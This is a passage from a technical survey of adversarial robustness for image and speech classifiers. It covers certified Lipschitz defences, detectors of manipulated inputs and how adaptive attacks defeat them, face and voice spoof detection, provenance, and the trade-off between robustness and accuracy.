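- **Add a penalty to the loss.** The penalty grows as a weight matrix W moves away from WᵀW = I, the condition for being orthogonal. This is simple, but the matrix ends up only close to orthogonal, so the constant is not strictly guaranteed.
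- **Compute the matrix from free numbers.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) turns it into an orthogonal one. In two dimensions, this formula always gives a rotation, whatever θ is. The network has to repeat the computation throughout training.
- **Move only among orthogonal matrices.** The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and takes each step along the curved surface that such matrices form.

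Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the last method in *LipNeXt*. When training steps are small, a few matrix multiplications approximate the curved step well. The errors accumulate, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions, which compute weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove, assuming that the edges of the picture wrap around, that a convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution merely shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, which makes it possible to train networks with two billion weights.

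Even when the Lipschitz constant L is known, a small gap between scores certifies only a small radius. Training therefore uses a loss that penalises any gap below √2 × L × ε, where ε is the desired radius. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34. A large gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness when L is unknown.

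Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed classifier's class probabilities makes them 1/σ-Lipschitz, whatever the base network. The difference between two transformed probabilities therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap between the top two by 2/σ gives the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues.

### The best certified accuracies

The best CIFAR-10 results for Lipschitz networks come from models trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces the BRO network, which builds orthogonal layers from reflections. All certified radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

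| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO, 68 million weights (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights (2026) | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The larger LipNeXt gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the largest radius. Without the generated images, making the network larger reduced certified accuracy at that radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. This drop resembles the robust overfitting in adversarial training.

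On ImageNet, the choice of method makes more difference.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 100,100 |
| BRO (2025) | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 1 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| Smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 100,100 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

The 2019 smoothed classifier did better than the 2026 Lipschitz network at radius 1, by about 15 points. It was also ahead at radius 36/255, or 0.14, because a classifier that certifies 49% of pictures at radius 0.5 certifies at least as many at any smaller radius. The smoothing figures come from only 500 pictures, which makes them uncertain by about 2 points, but the gaps are much larger. The Lipschitz networks take less computation, since they need only a single run, and their certificates have no sampling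 error.

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt gains 3 points over earlier work at radius 36/255, but the comparison is with BRO trained without generated images. When trained with generated images, BRO came within half a point of LipNeXt, using 86 million weights to LipNeXt's two billion. LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet without generated images, so it might still improve. Its gain at radius 1 is more convincing, since an earlier Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of only 14.2% there.

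These figures are comparable with attack-based scores only when the norm and radius match. The leading scores for adversarial training are for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes up to just under 2/255, and one of 36/255 does not cover a change of 1/255 in every colour value.

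The network that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10 kept 84.86% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. LipNeXt certified 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so the gap at 0.5 is at least 29 points. Part of this gap may be robustness that LipNeXt has but its certificate cannot prove. Attacking LipNeXt at the same radius would show how much.

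### Errors in certifying software

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found that a counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another because the two rounded differently. When the organisers changed the scoring to tolerate differences of one millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 62 to 495. Most of them came from SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs and can report a property as true without proving it. α,β-CROWN gave none under either scoring rule.

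Lipschitz certificates can be wrong if a layer's constant is underestimated. Programs often estimate the constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early and returns 80% of the true constant, the certified radius is 25% too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a well-known certifier that reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.58, although most of the test digits had adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, which makes its guarantee depend on rounding throughout training.

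### Certificates against patches

A norm certificate gives no useful protection against a sticker. Turning four pixels from black to white changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of √12, about 3.5, which is larger than any radius in the tables above. But a sticker covers only one part of the image, so a defense can classify different parts separately and take a majority vote.

Suppose a classifier labels a 32×32 picture from a vertical band four columns wide, with everything else hidden. It does this for all 32 positions of the band, which wraps around at the edge, and the most common label becomes the final answer. A patch five columns wide can overlap at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these bands. If the label is "frog" for 26 bands and "truck" for 6, the patch can at worst change the count to 18 against 14, so the answer is still "frog". In general, the patch cannot change the answer if the winning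 label leads by more than twice the number of bands the patch can overlap.

This proof involves no random noise and needs only 32 runs. It holds whatever the patch's content, brightness or position. Accuracy is lower, because each vote relies on a narrow strip that may contain nothing recognisable. The guarantee also assumes a maximum patch width, and a second patch elsewhere could change up to eight more votes. The same counting works for files, and in 2024 Saha and colleagues applied a noise-free version of smoothing to malware detection, where each vote can depend on a separate block of bytes.

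### How far certificates cover real attacks

A certificate's relevance depends on its set of allowed changes, and Gilmer and colleagues argued that norm balls describe few real attacks. Some researchers therefore certify robustness to changes closer to those a system will meet. One VNN-COMP test set covers tiny camera movements on an indoor robot that identifies objects, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Another uses German traffic signs and lets every pixel change by up to 15 steps out of 255, which does not cover someone putting a sticker on a sign.

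Text needs a different measure of distance because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Brau and colleagues describe a method that, after a single run, certifies that the label will stay the same within a certain number of edits, such as insertions, deletions or substitutions. Another VNN-COMP test set turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around a sentence and its known paraphrases. A verifier can then prove that every point in the box gets the same label, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

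A deployed system sees an input only after an attacker may have changed it. If the received picture has a certificate of at least ε and the attacker changed it by at most ε, the classifier would have given the original picture the same label. An attacker who exceeds ε can push the picture deep into the region of another label, where the classifier will give the wrong answer with a large, valid certificate.

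## Detecting manipulated inputs

A system that can't classify manipulated inputs correctly may still be able to refuse them. A detector is a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". A border gate that rejects a face can send the traveller to an officer, and a mail filter can hold a rejected message for review. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a detector as robust on an input x if it meets two conditions:

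- It gives the unaltered x its correct label.
- For every allowed change δ, it either rejects x + δ or gives it the correct label.

A program that rejects everything fails this test, because rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack. A detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly rejects 1% of normal inputs, which is its false-alarm rate. A million inputs then contain:

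- 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 90.
- 999,900 normal inputs, of which it rejects 9,999.

A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs would raise about 10,089 alarms on a million inputs containing 100 attacks. Only 90 of those alarms (0.9%) would be real. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share to just 1.0%, because nearly all the alarms come from normal inputs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. If 5% of inputs were attacks, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

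The detector is still informative when attacks are rare, since a rejected input is about 90 times as likely to be an attack as a randomly chosen one. Whether this information justifies 9,999 false alarms depends on the resources a second check requires.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a detector works when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the share of attacks a detector catches when its false-alarm rate is 1%.

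### Looking for unusual statistics

Many detectors rely on adversarial examples leaving a statistical trace in the pixels or in the network's activations, the numbers its internal layers produce. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the data spread along near a point, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance raises the number of neighbours from 10 to 40, the local dimension is 2, because 2² = 4. If the number rises to 320, the dimension is 5. The detector flags an input when the dimension around its activations is unusually high.

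Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the measure did not work on adversarial examples made on a different network. An attacker who transfers examples from another network would therefore evade it without trying to.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten earlier detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows its design but not its trained weights, and one who knows everything. No detector withstood the attacker with full knowledge. The table shows five of the detectors. The last column gives the average ℓ2 size of the change that fooled the classifier, without and with the detector.

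| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of the detector | Size of change, attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label for the classifier | caught 98.5% (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| A separate network that examines the picture | caught 98% (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| A separate network that examines activations | caught 81%, with 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 → 0.227 |
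| Closeness to the activations of training images | worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Disagreement between randomised runs of the network | caught 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST) |

Developers often tested their detectors only against weak attacks. One detector, a network that examines the classifier's activations, caught 99% of examples made with simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method, but did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade it.

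To defeat a separate detection network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. They built a function with one score per ordinary label and an extra score for "adversarial":

extra score = (detector output + 1) × highest ordinary score

The detector's output is positive when it classifies the input as adversarial. If the highest ordinary score is 8 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra "adversarial" label scores 12 and is chosen. If the detector's output is −0.5, the extra label scores 4 and the ordinary label is chosen. The combined model behaves like a classifier with 11 labels, so the usual attack can be used without modification, and it succeeded every time.

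An attacker without the detector's weights did almost as well as one with them. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the extra-label defence, each on a different half of the training data, then attacked one copy and tested the resulting inputs on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and the changes were only 4% larger.

One detector worked on MNIST because of how the dataset was made. It looked for changes along directions in which normal images hardly vary. In MNIST, these are mostly the border pixels, which are almost always black because the digits are centered. Attacks had slightly brightened those pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the method found no difference between normal and adversarial images. The detector had learned a correlation in its data, as any classifier does, and an attacker on MNIST could remove that signal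 by leaving the border unchanged and still carry out the attack.

The detector based on randomised runs resisted attack best. It switches off random parts of the network on each run and rejects an input if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then looked for a change that would fool many randomised versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defence, but people still couldn't see them.

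### Turning a detector into a classifier

Rejecting a suspicious picture sounds much easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr proved that, if computing time is unlimited, it is easier only by a factor of two in the size of the change. Take a detector that is robust to changes of up to ε. One can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust to changes of up to ε/2:

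1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the detector does not reject, and return the label of whatever turns up.
3. If the search finds nothing, return a random label.

Suppose the original picture x shows a frog, and the attacker has changed it by at most ε/2. If the detector labels the altered picture, the label must be "frog", because the picture is within ε of x. If the detector rejects it, the search for an accepted picture within ε/2 of the altered one must succeed, because x itself is that close and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must also be "frog".

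Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can tell that something is wrong, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. As with any code that detects up to two errors, the receiver can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the result.

The search in step 2 makes the construction impractical to deploy. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a distance of 4/255, the search covers about 10^2,931 pictures, and no known method is guaranteed to find an accepted one quickly when the detector is a neural network. The construction is still useful for checking claims about detectors.

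Conversely, given a classifier robust to changes of up to ε/2, one can build a detector robust up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labeled neighbour within ε/2. This detector rejects some normal inputs, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What strong detection claims imply

Tramèr showed that if a detector is 90% accurate against changes of up to 8/255, counting rejections of altered pictures as successes, then a slow classifier exists that is 90% accurate against changes of up to 4/255. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data scored about 79% at 4/255. Researchers would have been suspicious of a claim to beat that by 11 points, but they often accepted the equivalent claim about a detector.

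Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors in this way. For each, he subtracted the clean error, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%, which gives the lowest accuracy consistent with the developers' figures. For 12 of the detectors, the result implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table shows five of the 12.

| Dataset and detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best known classifier at half that budget |
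|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The MNIST row is the local-dimension detector. Classifiers have improved since 2021, but the larger claims would still be unusual. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, so it can score no higher at 10/255, where the detector in the third row implies at least 81%.

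The theorem does not disprove any of these claims. A developer could accept the implication and say that the detector is also a breakthrough in robust classification. None of the 14 papers made that claim, and most had not tested their detector against attacks designed for it.

The argument's weak point is that it allows unlimited computing time. If a very slow classifier could be far more robust than a fast one, a strong detector would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts this because adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so it seems to need more data, which the construction doesn't provide. The construction also uses its extra computing time only for classifying, not for training.

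Results for certified defences, whose figures are proven, fit the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector scored 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a certified classifier scored 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the detector scored 32% and the classifier 33%. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubled the budget a defence could withstand at a similar score, which is a real gain but much smaller than most detector papers claimed.

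The theorem requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size ε/2 add up to at most ε. Sticker size is not such a measure, because two stickers in opposite corners do not combine into one larger sticker. The theorem therefore leaves open whether detecting a sticker is much easier than classifying the image correctly despite it.

### Watching for similar queries

An online service can also compare each input with earlier ones. An attacker who estimates gradients by querying a model has to send many slightly different copies of the same image, which ordinary users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to catch the attacker before the adversarial example is finished.

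*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a monitor that computes the average distance from each new query to the k most similar queries in its history, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. If an attacker changes a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 8/255 per value, no two of the altered copies can be more than about 3.5 apart in ℓ2 distance. Unrelated photographs are normally much further apart. Monitors usually compare summaries of the pictures instead of raw pixels, so that a slight shift or rotation does not hide the resemblance.

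The 2019 monitor kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. It also cleared the history after each alarm. With k = 50, it needs 50 new queries in the history before it can check another, so 2,000 attack queries can trigger at most 39 alarms.

*Blacklight* (2020) addressed both problems by reducing each image to a short fingerprint and comparing fingerprints across all accounts. It rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones and clears its records about once a day. Its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack. In their tests, the success rate of standard attacks fell to 0%.

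These results did not hold against attacks designed to evade the monitors. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four monitors, including Blacklight, and raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. The attacks also kept a high success rate against several modified versions of the monitors.

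A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, which may send thousands of nearly identical stills of an empty corridor. No threshold helps against an attacker who makes the adversarial example on a substitute model and submits it once, since there are no similar queries to detect. Query monitoring may still stop careless attackers who use published tools unchanged.

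### Liveness tests for faces

For biometric systems, the usual kind of detection is presentation-attack detection, which tries to tell a live person from a copy shown to the sensor. A liveness test is one way to do this. CITeR (2025), a US research centre for identification technology, lists three kinds from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1:

- **Passive** tests examine the image or recording without asking for anything.
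- **Involuntary challenges** provoke a reaction that the person does not control, such as a change in pupil size, or light the face with random colours and check the reflection.
- **Voluntary challenges** ask the person to blink or smile at a certain moment, or to say randomly chosen words.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, a standard for testing biometric spoof detection, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), or false-alarm rate, is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER.

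*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 passive programs from 45 developers on about 21,000 genuine face pictures and 20,000 attacks of nine types. NIST described only the attack types that several developers could already detect well, so that developers would not tune their programs to the others. The table gives the best result for each type in the impersonation test, where the attacker poses as someone else.

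| Attack type | APCER when BPCER is 1% | BPCER when APCER is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 20% |

The best program differs from row to row, so no single product achieves all of these figures. The silicone-mask result comes from only 207 pictures, and a program with a true APCER of 1.4% would have about a 5% chance of detecting all of them.

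The zoomed pictures show the same attacks, cropped to remove the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. Every program did worse on them, and some did much worse. Those programs had probably relied partly on the edges and hands, which an attacker can keep out of the picture.

When the attacker only wanted to avoid recognition, as a banned gambler might at a casino, the best program missed 62% of type 4 attacks at a BPCER of 1%. Adding up the scores of four good programs was more accurate than using the best single program on every impersonation attack. Some programs did better with video than with a single still.

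Ngan and colleagues suggest limiting false alarms (BPCER) where fraud is rare or does little harm, as at automatic border gates, and limiting missed attacks (APCER) where fraud does serious harm, as with access to a bank account. If one in 10,000 travellers is an attacker, a gate with a BPCER of 1% stops about 100 honest travellers for every attacker who tries to get through.

The test used publicly documented kinds of attack, which developers could have prepared for, so the software may do worse against new kinds than the figures suggest. It covered only passive software, not systems that use challenges or special sensors. It also excluded attacks that feed video straight into the camera software, as the Chinese tax fraudsters did.

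### Fake voices the detector has not heard

Results on voices better show how detectors handle new kinds of fakes. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams train detectors on some kinds of synthetic speech and test them on others. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024) describes the design of the fifth edition. The training set has eight kinds of attack, and the test set has 16 different ones, with about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fakes. This edition drew on recordings of thousands of people on many kinds of devices, while earlier editions used about 100 speakers in a quiet studio. Contributors tuned their fake voices to fool both a speaker-recognition system and a set of fake-voice detectors, and for the first time the organisers added adversarial changes to some recordings.

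Teams usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. A standard detector from the organisers had an equal error rate of 29.12% on the test set. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the best system among teams that could use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.59%. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the 53 teams' systems did well overall but did worse under adversarial attacks and neural compression, which uses a neural network to shrink a recording.

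A system's error rate can vary widely between attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.60% for its system on the whole test set, but rates for individual attacks ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%. The lowest and highest rates both came from ready-made voice-cloning programs that can copy a speaker they were not trained on, so the type of program did not predict how hard it would be to detect. Among the attacks the paper singles out, an adversarially altered voice had the second-highest rate, 4.97%. Compression made less difference, with rates between 2.88% and 4.48%. On another dataset, SpoofCeleb, the same system's rate was 0.03%.

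Spoofed-speech detectors have performed poorly on newer fakes. The best systems had almost no errors on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, but *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that this accuracy did not carry over to other attacks, because the detectors had learned cues specific to their training data. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites studies in which detectors trained on the 2019 data had equal error rates of roughly 19% to 39% on newer collections, where random guessing would give 50%. Detectors built on models first trained on large amounts of genuine speech carry over better, perhaps because they have learned more about real voices and depend less on the quirks of particular fakes.

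The challenge's scoring also assumes that fakes are fairly common. Its main measure is

cost = β × share of genuine recordings rejected + share of fakes accepted

β = (cost of rejecting a genuine recording / cost of accepting a fake) × (share of genuine recordings / share of fakes)

The challenge organisers assume that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. The weight β on the rate of rejecting genuine recordings, relative to the rate of accepting fakes, is therefore 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9. If one recording in 10,000 were fake, β would be about 1,000. A bank with that rate of fraud would need a much more lenient threshold than the one that scores best in the challenge, and would catch fewer fakes.

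### Checking the cause instead of the signal

All of these detectors examine a signal to test whether its usual cause produced it. Other methods try to check the cause more directly, by adding a sensor, issuing an unpredictable challenge or verifying where a file came from.

A second sensor can help detect a spoofed input by measuring another property of the object in front of the camera. According to CITeR, Apple's Face ID takes ordinary pictures and depth measurements in a random order and projects a random pattern specific to the device. A flat photograph has the wrong depth, and a recording made earlier has the wrong order and pattern. But a well-made mask has roughly the right depth, so the second sensor makes spoofing harder without ruling it out.

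Suppose a camera check accepts 13% of one type of attack and a depth check accepts 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.3% of the attacks pass both. If the masks that fool the depth check also fool the camera, 10% still pass. Adding a check can also raise the number of false alarms, since two checks that each reject 1% of honest users will together reject up to 2%. A second sensor helps most when it measures something the attacker can't easily control, such as the engine heat that an inflatable decoy lacks.

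A random challenge tests whether an input is being produced live. If a system asks a caller to read out four random digits, a recording prepared in advance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A program that clones a voice during the call can read out any digits, so the system must still judge whether the voice is synthetic.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from. A camera can use a secret key to attach a digital signature to each picture. Changing a single pixel value makes the signature invalid, whether or not the change affects the classifier. Under Bayes' rule, a valid signature is strong evidence because almost nobody without the key can produce one. Unlike the other signals, it relies on mathematics and the secrecy of the key rather than on how often something happened in past data. Provenance therefore avoids the difficulty, but only for the narrower question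 of whether a particular camera produced the file.

A signature doesn't verify what was in front of the lens. A signing camera will produce a correctly signed picture of a printed face or a stop sign with stickers on it. If the signing key is safe, provenance would stop an attacker who alters the file after capture or replaces the camera's video. The key's safety is hard to guarantee on a phone the attacker owns, and Ngan and colleagues note that software can pass off a virtual camera as the real one.

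Provenance checks also cause false alarms. A bank can require customers to use an app that signs its pictures, but a public website can't reject every unsigned picture, because most legitimate ones are unsigned. Resizing or compressing a signed picture breaks the signature unless the editing program signs a record of the change. As long as most files are unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence of an attack.

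## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

The classifiers that best resist adversarial examples usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this, which differ in what would fix the problem:

- The robust models built so far are less accurate. Better training might close the gap.
- Every robust model must be less accurate, because of the data themselves. No training method could then close the gap.
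- Every robust model trained on too few examples will be less accurate. More data could then close the gap.

### How much accuracy robust models lose today

A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues note, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged. To measure how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust, one has to compare it with an ordinary network. Papers on new defences rarely include the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

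Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* pairs each of 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboards with the published accuracy of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table shows averages. CIFAR-100 is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels, so it has 500 training images per label instead of 5,000.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy | Loss, exact matches only |
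|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the average robust model makes about two and a half times as many mistakes on clean images as its ordinary counterpart. If the ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong, then by Goodfellow's break-even calculation the average robust model has higher overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 12% of inputs. The break-even share is about 15% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-100.

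The comparison is rough. Of the 184 matches Bunzel found, 94 are proxies. For example, he found no published accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, so he used the 95.34% of a smaller relative. Only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have exact matches, so the lower figure of 14.0 points may be due to which models those are. On ImageNet, the ordinary networks were trained with their original recipes instead of newer, better ones, which makes the loss look smaller than it is.

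A few robust models appear to lose no accuracy. The largest advantage over a matched network is 0.4 points, on both CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and ImageNet. These cases are weak evidence that robustness need not reduce accuracy, because the CIFAR-10 comparison used a proxy and the ImageNet one used an old recipe. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model as 64%, which is below the average in the tables. The tables are the safer source because they agree with the text and with one another.

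The loss of accuracy in robust models has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2020 averaged 60.3% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best ordinary model improved only from 90.2% to 91.0%. At least part of the loss in 2020 was therefore avoidable.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 standard ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a model shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the models also differed in design and training, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself makes a model fragile.

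### A task in which no classifier can have both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a robust classifier must lose some accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 2/√d = 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.02y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

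An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.04 can subtract 0.04y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.02y to −0.02y. The sign of the weak features' average is then right only 2.3% of the time. The same change can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
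| Best combination of all features | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The weak features are non-robust features, so the most accurate classifier uses them and the most robust one ignores them. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, against ℓ∞ changes of 2η or more, a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 76% accurate.

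Out of 1,000 inputs, the strong feature is right on 950 and wrong on 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it gets at least 40 of those 50 right. The strong and weak features disagree on these 50 inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time. The attack makes the other 950 inputs look like this group, with the strong feature pointing to the correct label and the weak ones to the wrong label. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 20% of the 950 right, which is 190 inputs, or 19% of the total.

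The bound holds for every possible classifier, so more data or computation would not overcome it. To see whether real data behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Letting an ordinary classifier use more of the weakly related pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

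### Do photographs behave like the invented task?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attack in this task may change the true label. A typical attacked input might have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.02. Among unaltered inputs that look like this, 99.4% have the label −1, so the data support a classifier that answers −1.

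When an attacker alters an input and the classifier's answer changes, whether the new answer is an error depends on what the label y means. If y records a fact the attacker can't alter, such as whether a file contains an exploit, the original label still holds and the attack has worked. If y only describes what the input looks like, the attacker has produced a real member of the other class, such as an MNIST "3" altered until it looks like a "5".

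In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close together the classes lie in four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
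|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates that had two labels.

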